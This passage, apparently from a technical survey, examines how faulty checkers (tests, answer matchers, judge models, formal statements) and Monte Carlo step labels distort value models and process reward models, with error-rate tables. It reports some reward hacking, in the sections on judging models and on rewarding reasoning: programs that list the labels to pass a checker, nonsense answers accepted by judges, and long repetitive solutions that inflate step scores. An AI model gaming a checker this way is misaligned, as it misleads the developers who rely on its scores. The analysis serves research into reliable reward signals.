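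All these figures are shares of tasks found vulnerable. A task counts if a single wrong patch passes its tests, even if those tests would catch every mistake a policy ordinarily makes. The share of ordinary accepted patches that are wrong is more useful for a value model, and Rajan estimated that too. In the data behind one open coding agent, language models judged 6.9% of 873 accepted patches that differed from the reference fix to be wrong. One of the wrong patches left a program able to load only 400 of its 589 lexers, the components that split source code into tokens. The corresponding rates were 5.4% in data from R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a third collection. The first figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewing model.

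Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym, another training set, where 26.1% of 1,854 distinct patches that passed were wrong. The two audits used different policies. Rajan reviewed patches that gave a different result on an input described in the issue, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted patches that broke something the fix should have left alone. Each method misses most of what the other finds, so both rates are probably too low.

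If a value model correctly gives a patch a 0.80 chance of passing, then at SWE-Gym's rate the patch has about a 0.59 chance of passing and being right, and about a 0.21 chance of passing and being wrong.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-Gym's tests also reject some acceptable fixes. Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine every condition that a fix must newly satisfy. When a condition looked too narrow, the models wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. On 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. Two authors independently reviewed 45 of the flagged conditions without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 conditions, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled whether a fix had to meet the condition.

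One such task comes from the data library pandas. The issue asks for a warning that a certain kind of input is deprecated but does not give the wording, and the test requires the exact sentence that the original developers wrote. In one group of eight attempts, all eight patches added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because their wording differed. A value model trained on these labels would learn to rely on the wording of the warning, which has nothing to do with whether the patch does what the issue asks.

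OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which it selected because models solved them inconsistently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. According to Rajan, the tests for at least 59.4% of the audited tasks rejected correct solutions. This rate should not be extended to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, because OpenAI selected troublesome ones for the audit.

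Adding tests to catch wrong programs can cause more correct programs to fail. The developers of one strengthened version of SWE-bench Verified inspected their new tests and found that, on 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix.

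A benchmark can still accept wrong patches after careful, laborious repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an overhaul of a 731-task benchmark in which an automated audit flagged 387 tasks for revision. In the final round alone, engineers repaired 68 tasks and discarded 89. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the cleaned benchmark and got wrong patches accepted on 23.

The reference solution can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One of them, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month because it is missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed the bug. If more tests were generated by running this solution, the expected result for 31 December would be "invalid", so a correct program would fail and one with the same bug would pass. A value model trained on those labels would learn to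 score the buggy program higher. Liu and colleagues avoided this by rewriting all the reference solutions before they generated tests.

### How answer matchers go wrong

An answer matcher first has to find the final answer. Many matchers look for it inside a box, which the policy is told to produce with a LaTeX command. Suppose an attempt at the coin problem ends with "so the probability is 1/2" and no box. The matcher finds nothing and records a failure. A value model trained on such labels would learn to predict failure for unboxed answers, whether or not they are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

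The matcher then checks whether two expressions are equal. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested this step by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection is an error. Four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Two were configurations of math-verify, the library that Wang and colleagues used to label the 2.5 million solutions for their value model. The default configuration accepted 79.9% and the other 53.8%, and the two disagreed on half of all cases.

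Those percentages come from constructed rewrites, which contain stray full stops and line breaks at a different rate than a policy's outputs do. They show which errors are possible and how much the results depend on a setting that papers seldom report. Another matcher could not parse 12.7% of the rewrites and returned no verdict on them. If the training code records a missing verdict as a failure, each of these becomes a false negative.

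The best source for error rates on real answers is *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They collected several language models' answers to problems from four mathematics training sets, and used GPT-4o to decide which answers matched the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples. Three rule-based matchers rejected between 7% and 14% of the strongest model's correct answers on average, and the strictest rejected 22% on the hardest set. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference was π/4. A value model trained on such verdicts would underrate solutions that use degrees.

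These matchers had a precision of about 0.99 or better, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. They could still have accepted more than 1% of the wrong answers. On the hardest set, the Hugging Face matcher had a precision of 0.988 and accepted 87.7% of correct answers. If 80% of the answers were correct, it would have accepted about 4% of the wrong ones.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, or about a million in total. A rule-based matcher rejected 226,000 that had a boxed answer. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The paper's abstract calls the 38.5% a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. If nearly all the other answers passed and were correct, the matcher rejected about 10% of correct answers, in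 line with Huang and colleagues. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

Matchers can accept wrong answers too. One of the four in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. For example, if the correct answer is 184,756, the number of ways to choose 10 people from 20, this matcher would accept any whole number within 18 of it. A value model trained on these labels would learn to predict that an off-by-one answer fails only when the correct answer is small.

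The answer key may also be wrong. Xu and colleagues found three incorrect reference answers without looking for them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a published problem whose stated solution to an equation has two variables swapped. If a matcher used that solution as its key, correct answers would always fail, and a value model trained on those labels would predict almost certain failure on the problem.

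### Judging models

A language model judge can recognise that 45° equals π/4, but it can also approve a wrong answer, which strict matching rules rarely do. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems taken from MATH, Gupta and Joshi report that a judging model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Youden's index, which is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates, is 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the matcher. A value model trained on the judge's labels would learn to give a score of 0.39 to answers with a 0.10 chance of being correct, compared with 0.09 if it were trained on the matcher's labels.

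Judges do much better when they only have to compare an answer with a reference. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, did this with a precision between 0.98 and 1.00 on the strongest policy's answers. Its precision fell as low as 0.64 when they gave it only the answers that a rule-based matcher had not accepted. Those answers tend to be harder to compare with the reference, and a much larger share of them are wrong, so a larger share of the judge's passes are mistakes.

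Some trained judges are strict rather than lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, though the wrong answers were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot. Some rule-based checkers, in turn, are too lenient. One checker for logic puzzles tests only whether a program labels the given examples correctly, so a program that lists the labels passes without containing any general rule. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker is too strict or too lenient depends more on what it compares and who built it than on whether it is rule-based or a model. Rajan's results support this, since tests usually err by accepting wrong programs, but most of the model-written tests in that study rejected the reference fix.

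Judges also sometimes accept obvious nonsense, an error that ordinary answers don't expose. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with nonsense answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, accepted 44.4% of the answers that consisted of an empty symbol, such as a lone bracket. Two judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning accepted at most 1.1% of any of the main types of nonsense. A value model trained on normal answers would learn nothing about this error, because none of those answers would be a lone bracket. The error starts to matter when a policy learns to produce such answers.

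### Formal proofs

Lean rarely accepts an invalid formal proof, and when it does, the fault lies in the software around its kernel, the small core program that checks each step. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, that let a Lean command report success without the kernel checking the result. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug.

Most faults arise earlier, when someone translates the intended problem into a formal statement. Some translations are too easy. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which equality holds, but the Lean version contained only the inequality. Others change the meaning by accident. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. This can make a true statement false, and then every attempt to prove it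 fails.

Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice, because any conclusion follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports this fault in a Lean statement of a result about Fresnel integrals. The statement had passed an earlier check that translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics and compares it with the original. The project now also replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes, the assumptions probably contradict each other. A value model trained on such a statement would learn to give a high score to any attempt that finds the contradiction, even though the attempt proves nothing about Fresnel integrals.

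Nobody has a good estimate of how often benchmark statements are faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine-checkable certificate confirms the fault. These counts don't give an overall fault rate, because many of the statements are copies of one another, some warnings may be false alarms, and the checks cannot detect a statement that is sound but expresses the wrong problem.

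### The measured rates

| Checker | Error | Rate | Share of what | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval tests | Accept wrong programs | 14% | GPT-4's accepted programs | 2023, Liu and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified tests | Accept wrong patches | 22.4% or 57.8%, depending on the attacker | Tasks attacked | 2026, Rajan |
| Tests behind an open agent's training data | Accept wrong patches | 6.9% | Accepted patches that differ from the reference | 2026, Rajan |
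| SWE-Gym tests | Accept wrong patches | 26.1% | Distinct accepted patches | 2026, Zhang and colleagues |
| SWE-Gym tests | Reject correct patches | 55% | Tasks with at least one such rejection | 2026, Zhang and colleagues |
| Rule-based matchers, mathematics | Reject correct answers | 7–14% | Correct answers | 2025, Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based matchers, general science | Reject correct answers | 42–65% | Correct answers | 2025, Huang and colleagues |
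| Rule-based matcher, mathematics | Rejects correct answers | 38.5% | Rejected answers | 2025, Xu and colleagues |
| Four matcher configurations | Fail to accept correct answers | 5–46% | Constructed rewrites of the reference | 2026, Xin |
| Matcher with 0.01% tolerance | Accepts wrong answers | 100% | Off-by-one answers it judged, reference of 10,000 or more | 2026, Xin |
| Judging model, MATH-500 | Accepts wrong answers | 33.6% | Wrong answers | 2026, Gupta and Joshi |
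| AceMath-7B-RM | Rejects correct answers | 39.2% | Correct answers | 2026, Gupta and Joshi |

An error rate can be used directly in the formula for pass probability only if it is a share of wrong answers or of correct answers, and only for policies and problems similar to those it was measured on.

### Why the average rate is not enough

Almost all the errors described above are persistent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a study of training on weak tests, notes that a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. For a value model, this persistence matters more than the average error rate.

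When the running example's checker errs at random, a value model that can recognise wrong programs scores them 0.15 and correct ones 0.95. Now suppose the checker still accepts 15% of wrong programs, but it accepts every median program that mishandles lists of even length and no other wrong program. A value model that learned to recognise this bug would score the buggy programs 1.00, higher than the correct ones.

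The error rate also depends on the kind of problem. The Hugging Face matcher accepted 95% of correct answers on MATH, 88% on the hardest mathematics set and 47% on general science. If an answer of each kind had a 0.90 chance of being correct and the matcher accepted no wrong answers, the pass probabilities would be about 0.86, 0.79 and 0.42. A developer who read these as chances of being correct would conclude that the policy was bad at science, when the low figure came from the matcher rejecting correct answers.

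The link between errors and difficulty is particularly strong in SWE-Gym. Zhang and colleagues gave a policy eight attempts at each task. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human annotators' labels from an earlier study show a similar gap, 61% against 21%. Much of the apparent difficulty therefore comes from the tests. On one task the policy failed all eight attempts, but it passed seven out of eight after the researchers added a sentence to the issue stating the missing requirement. A value model trained on the original task would have predicted a near-zero chance of success and been well calibrated to the tests, but a system that used it to abandon unpromising attempts would have discarded correct work.

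Wang and colleagues dropped every problem that the policy never solved, but this removes only some of the wrong labels. In the SWE-Gym sample, it would remove 57 of the 142 tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. The other 85 have ordinary-looking pass rates, so they can't be identified as faulty from the verdicts.

Because errors cluster by problem, estimating their rate precisely also takes more answers than it would if they were independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on answers to the same problem, in groups of eight answers. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors are independent, and 1 would mean that the checker is wrong on all of a problem's answers or none. Gupta and Joshi note that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. The standard correction for clustered samples divides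 the number of answers by 1 + 7 × 0.53, or 4.7, to get the effective sample size. An audit of 800 answers, eight from each of 100 problems, would therefore estimate the error rate about as precisely as 170 answers from 170 different problems.

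## What does a value model learn from correct answers reached by flawed reasoning?

Suppose a problem asks how many posts a straight 60-metre fence needs if the posts stand 5 metres apart. The policy writes that the fence has 60 ÷ 5 = 13 sections and that each section needs one post, so the answer is 13. Both steps are wrong. The fence has 12 sections, and it needs one more post than sections because a post stands at each end. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 13 is correct.

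The answer matcher records a pass because the final answer is correct. That label is wrong only if the developer meant success to require valid reasoning, the strictest of the three readings discussed earlier. The flawed reasoning doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know how many posts to buy, but a student who applied the second step to a 100-metre fence would buy 20 posts instead of the 21 it needs.

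A value model trained on final-answer labels learns how much each kind of flaw lowers the chance of a right answer, which can differ from how serious the flaw is. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that finds x = −5 instead of the correct x = 5, on a problem that asks only for |x|. If errors like this never change the final answer, training on the labels won't teach the model to score them lower.

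### How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

In an early study, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) read solutions by Minerva, the language model they built at Google for mathematics and science, to 100 questions from MATH, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. They estimated that 8% of its correct answers rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The share was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, although with at most 20 correct answers per level, the 30% represents no more than six flawed solutions. On problems where only one of 256 attempts reached the right answer, about 30% of those correct attempts used flawed reasoning.

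*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made a much larger count. Twelve open models wrote solutions to problems from four datasets, and annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the earliest wrong step in each. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave the same result. These are the figures for solutions with a correct final answer.

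| Dataset | Level | Correct answers examined | With a flawed step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The true shares may be somewhat higher. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators could not agree, and the annotators had more trouble agreeing on flawed solutions than on sound ones. But they also counted a missing justification as an error, which a more lenient reader might not.

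The share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning rises with difficulty, for the same reason that a weaker policy has a larger share of wrong answers among its passes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the earlier formula for pass probability, with valid reasoning replacing a correct answer and the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer replacing the false positive rate. Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 10% of the time and valid reasoning always does. If 80% of attempts have valid reasoning, about 2% of the right answers come from flawed reasoning. If 5% of attempts have valid reasoning, 14.5% reach the right answer, and 66% of those are flawed. A value model that correctly predicts the 14.5% chance of a right answer would then overstate the 5% chance of a valid solution almost threefold.

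Sampling more answers doesn't eliminate correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama and Qwen models write many attempts at each problem, up to 256 in some tests. They chose one by best-of-N, weighted voting or tree search, and people checked the chosen solutions step by step. Accuracy generally rose with more attempts, both when only the final answer had to be correct and when the reasoning also had to be valid, but the gap between the two persisted.

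The flawed share again rose with difficulty and also depended on the policy. On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a higher flawed share than a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors.

Researchers often treat pass@N, the share of problems on which at least one of N attempts is right, as the ceiling for any method of choosing among those attempts. In the same study, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that best-of-N fell far short of that ceiling when they counted final answers, but the gap was smaller when they counted only valid solutions. Some of the apparent room for improvement from a better value model therefore consisted of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning.

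### Miracle steps

Mang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on rewards for correct final answers alone. Four annotators sorted 131 cases of flawed reasoning behind its correct answers into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was taking a step without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

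In 21 cases the derivation made no progress towards the answer, and then the right result appeared without justification. Mang and colleagues call these "miracle steps" and suspect that the model had memorised the answers. To test this, they made the model answer without reasoning and examined its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They note that this is only a correlation and that educated guessing may also contribute.

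If the policy has memorised the answer to a problem, completions from almost any point in a solution will tend to reach it, however bad the preceding steps are. The value model can then predict success from the problem alone and learn very little about the reasoning. On a new problem, whose answer the policy has not memorised, the same bad steps would reduce the chance of success far more.

Stronger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Leading models of 2025 were tested on 32 questions for which every correct answer obtained from the small model had flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, four of them with flawed reasoning, while o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. This selection favours questions on which shortcuts work, so flawed reasoning would probably be less common on ordinary questions.

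### Audits of newer models and the problem of definitions

Training on final answers can reduce the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, even though it doesn't reward valid reasoning directly. Ye and colleagues had Claude audit the correct answers of a seven-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning and found flawed reasoning in 26% of them. After training with GRPO, the share was 8% on the test problems. The two audits may not have covered equally difficult problems, but the formula predicts a fall if training raises the share of valid reasoning.

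A version of GRPO that also filtered out suspect solutions reduced the share to 6%. Distinguishing 6% from 8% with 95% confidence takes about 1,250 audited answers from each model. Ye and colleagues describe an audit by Claude as an approximation to careful human judgment.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) examines a current reasoning model, nemotron-3-super, on the 2026 AIME problems. The model got 80% of its attempts right. A panel of language models found an average of 0.99 defects per solution with a correct answer, 0.17 of them fatal. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. At most 17% of the correct answers therefore came from a solution with a fatal defect, since one solution can contain several.

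*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 solutions from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. It classes the reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers as flawed, depending on the model. The average on GSM8K was 55%, compared with 3.5% in ProcessBench. The two studies used different models, but much of the gap probably comes from how the paper defines flawed reasoning, which includes any solution that scores below 0.8 on its scale of reasoning quality.

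The definition of a flaw matters even more for reasoning models, which often try an idea, reject it and start again. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts the first false statement as an error even if the model later corrects it, but does not count a missing derivation alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues' reviewers, by contrast, treated a missing essential step as a flaw and could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. A solution with a small error that the model later corrects could therefore count as flawed in the first study and sound in the second.

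### How Monte Carlo labels score a step

Training a model to notice flawed steps requires labels for steps rather than whole answers. Human labels are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo labels. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each, and split every solution into steps at the blank lines. To label each step, they had a model write eight new completions from it and compared the final answers with the reference.

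The eight results can give a soft label, the usual share of successes, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Once a step gets a 0, the researchers discard the steps after it.

The first step of the fence solution falsely states that 60 ÷ 5 = 13. Suppose that in six of the eight completions, the policy corrects the division to 12 and adds a post, giving 13. In one, it keeps the 13 sections and forgets the extra post, which also gives 13. In the last, it keeps the 13 sections and adds a post, giving 14. Seven completions pass, so the false step gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1.

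From a valid first step on an olympiad problem, the policy might reach the correct answer only 10% of the time. The step's expected soft label is then 0.10. All eight completions fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the hard label will often mark this valid step as an error. A false step that the policy repairs 10% of the time would get the same labels on average, however many completions the researchers sampled.

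Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, show that a reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels can score a correct step too low and an incorrect step too high. In one solution, the policy correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, and the reward model gives the step 40 out of 100. In another, the policy treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37, and the reward model gives the step 89.

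### A value model or a judge of steps?

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that training on Monte Carlo labels produces the wrong kind of model for judging steps. The completions used to make these labels measure the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, not whether the current step is correct, so a network trained on them becomes a value model.

To test the practical effect, they trained process reward models on four sets of labels and evaluated them in two ways. On ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. In best-of-8, the model picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer is scored.

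| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, from the public Math-Shepherd dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, the researchers' own | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators, from the PRM800K dataset | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels judged steps best, although its dataset was the smallest and covered only MATH problems. The model trained on the researchers' own Monte Carlo labels scored highest in best-of-8, but the differences were small, and a majority vote over the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all four models. The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions with different labels.

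The results on sound solutions fit the olympiad example above. On GSM8K, the model trained on the researchers' Monte Carlo labels found no errors in 91% of sound solutions. On OlympiadBench that fell to 41%, compared with 87% for the model trained on human labels. The Monte Carlo model had apparently learned to treat steps on hard problems as errors because the policy rarely solved those problems.

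The most direct evidence on flawed reasoning comes from the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but contain a wrong step. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels located the wrong step in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four datasets, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. The first model had learned almost nothing from its labels about errors that don't change the final answer.

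The distinction also determines how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is valid. Values shouldn't be multiplied, because each one already takes the rest of the solution into account. If the policy has an 80% chance of success after each of three steps, the product is 51%, but the chance of success is still 80%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a judging model.

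### Why a high score for a false step can be right

Xie and colleagues object to Monte Carlo labels because the correctness of a step "should be invariant to policy choice". That requirement is fair for a judge of steps, but a value model should depend on the policy. If the policy repairs a false step seven times in eight, 0.875 is an accurate forecast of success, and 0 would be badly wrong.

This reply is stronger for current reasoning models. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which statements in a solution serve as premises for later ones, and finds that most of these models' errors aren't used to derive the final answer. It warns that choosing answers by the validity of their steps alone would probably work poorly for such models. On AIME problems, however, GPT-oss and models without long reasoning used a larger share of their errors in deriving the answer.

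Search, early stopping and critics all require forecasts of whether an attempt will eventually succeed. In the fence example, a search that abandoned each attempt after its first false statement would discard seven eventual successes out of eight.

Validity matters when someone will reuse the steps or when a reviewer is looking for the gap in a proof. For example, a model that imitates the solution may copy the false step without being able to repair it. For these uses, a score of 0.875 on a false step is misleading, and better calibration to final answers would not fix that.

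Changes in value give some information about errors. If the policy's success rate is 98% before the false step and 87.5% after it, the step did some harm. But a valid step can also lower the value, for instance by starting a long calculation when a short argument was available. Eight completions are also too few to measure a drop this small, since each estimate near 0.875 has a standard error of about 0.12.

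### Correcting the step labels

Several methods are meant to make Monte Carlo labels better evidence of validity. The simplest is to check the labels against a second model's judgment. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter judging model check each solution, and kept only the roughly 40% for which it and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the location of the first error. A model trained on these solutions judged steps about as well as one trained on the judging model's labels for the whole set.

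Xie and colleagues use a language model to check whether each completion that reached the right answer did so by explicitly correcting the step in question. If it did, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the fence example, the six completions that repair the division would become failures. The seventh, in which the second error cancels the first, would still pass because it corrects nothing. The soft label would fall from 0.875 to 0.125, but the hard label, which Xie and colleagues use, would remain 1.

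The correction improved the labels, but they were still far from reliable. On steps that people had labelled, the original Monte Carlo labels agreed with the human judgment 61–67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the completions. The corrected labels agreed 67–71% of the time.

The second stage, noise-aware training, first fits a reward model to the corrected labels. The model then rescores every step, and its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set threshold. The researchers train again on the revised labels and repeat the process with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They argue that few labels are still wrong, so a strong disagreement more likely reflects a bad label than a bad prediction. That seems inconsistent with labels that disagree with people about 30% of the time. The procedure could also reinforce any systematic mistake the model has learned.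 Even so, the results were much better than with ordinary labels, as the table below shows.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) use no outside judge. They compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found that the policy's success rate on a problem helps predict which way the labels err. When the policy seldom succeeds, the labels often place the first error too early, because the policy fails even from valid steps. On problems that a capable policy usually solves, the labels tend to place it too late, because the policy corrects the real error.

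SCAN therefore uses only problems that the policy usually solves. It also replaces the hard labels of steps shortly before the apparent first error with

step label = min(value after the step ÷ success rate on the whole problem, 1)

Suppose the policy solves a problem 80% of the time. A step from which six of eight completions succeed gets a score of 0.75 ÷ 0.80 = 0.94, and a step from which two succeed gets 0.31. Hard labels would have given both a 1. Dividing by the policy's overall success rate shows whether the step made success less likely, which is closer to whether the step was wrong than the raw chance of success is.

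The method also saves computation. Sampling eight completions from every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 completions, so the researchers label steps only in solutions with a wrong final answer. With a small model writing the completions, this took 6% of the usual computation. But when a solution's final answer is correct, SCAN treats every step as valid without checking it. If the fence solution came from a problem the policy usually solves, it would enter the training set as an example of good reasoning. Choosing easier problems makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them.

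All the reward models in this table have about seven billion parameters.

| Training labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Xie and colleagues | 128,000 | 30.4 |
| The same, with repaired errors corrected | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| The same, with noise-aware training added | 128,000 | 57.4 |
| SCAN, smaller set | 101,000 | 56.8 |
| SCAN, larger set | 197,000 | 59.1 |
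| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo and judging model in agreement, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | 1,500,000 | 73.5 |

The SCAN paper's abstract reports an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of a language model prompted to find errors, not of a reward model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels. Models with similar F1 scores can also have different weaknesses. On Omni-MATH, the larger SCAN model accepted 53% of sound solutions, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels, but offset this by finding more of the errors.

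The models improved less at choosing answers than at judging steps. In best-of-8 tests by Xie and colleagues, accuracy rose from 71.5% with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 75.9% with noise-aware training, while majority voting scored 75.8%. On other problems, the larger SCAN model from Ding and colleagues beat majority voting by slightly more, 70.1% to 68.7%.

### Rewarding the reasoning

Step scores can also influence which solutions the policy learns from. Ye and colleagues first tried the common approach of adding a process reward model's average step score to the reward for a correct answer. This reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 49.9% to 47.3%, and the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that earned high step scores.

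The PROF method uses the step scores only to select training examples. The policy generates more answers than training needs, and PROF ranks the correct ones by their average step score and discards the lowest. Average accuracy rose to 51.7%. When PROF discarded half of the correct answers from the untrained model, it removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter is helpful but weak. By these figures, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning would fall from 26% to about 18% after filtering.

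Ye and colleagues also report that completions succeed more often from the steps of PROF's solutions than from those of GRPO's, and take this as a sign of better reasoning. But these success rates are Monte Carlo values, which measure how easy it is to finish a solution correctly from a given step, not whether the step is valid.

Mang and colleagues replaced the reward. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as checking a theorem's conditions or justifying each step in the argument. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model to score each solution from 0 to 10 against its rubric. At detecting flawed solutions that reached correct answers, this model had an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing process reward model and 0.55 for a language model given only a list of common flaws.

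With outcome rewards, the policy produced at least one correct answer with valid reasoning in 1,024 attempts on 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems. Using the rubric score as the reward raised that share to 62.6%. Across the benchmarks, it also reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed derivations.

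Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which solutions were valid in these tests, so the policy trained on its rubrics might have had an advantage. However, its judgments agreed well with those of human experts, with an F1 of 0.90, and there was no sign that the model favoured the rubric-trained policy. The rubric scores are less dependable, since 17.6% of the solutions that received the full 10 points in the detection test were flawed.

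## How can one tell whether a calibrated score tracks correctness?

Whether a value model's scores can be read as probabilities of correctness depends on what the researchers compared them with, even if a paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1. Published studies usually compare the scores with an automatic checker's verdicts. Comparing them with adjudicated correctness requires an audit, in which people or a much stronger checker judge a sample of the answers.

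### Calibration to the share of successful completions

Park and colleagues measured how far the scores of existing process reward models were from a policy's actual success rate. They had the policy write solutions to 500 problems from the MATH training set, then sampled several completions from the end of each step. They retrained the reward models to predict the share of those completions that reached the reference answer.

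An ordinary loss would train the model to predict roughly the average success rate of the half-written answers it can't distinguish. If a system uses that average to decide how many attempts to sample, it will sample too few for every answer whose true rate is lower. Park and colleagues therefore gave the model separate outputs for different percentiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, and trained them with a quantile loss. For the 10th percentile, the loss for an output r is 0.1 × (s − r) if r is below the observed share of successes s, and 0.9 × (r − s) if r is above it. An overestimate adds nine times as much loss as an underestimate of the same size, so the average loss is lowest when only a tenth of the observed shares fall below r.

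Suppose the answers that look alike have success rates spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The median is 0.5 and the 10th percentile is 0.26. For a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, the earlier formula gives 7 attempts with the median and 16 with the 10th percentile. If an answer's true rate is 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 92% with 7 attempts and 99.7% with 16.

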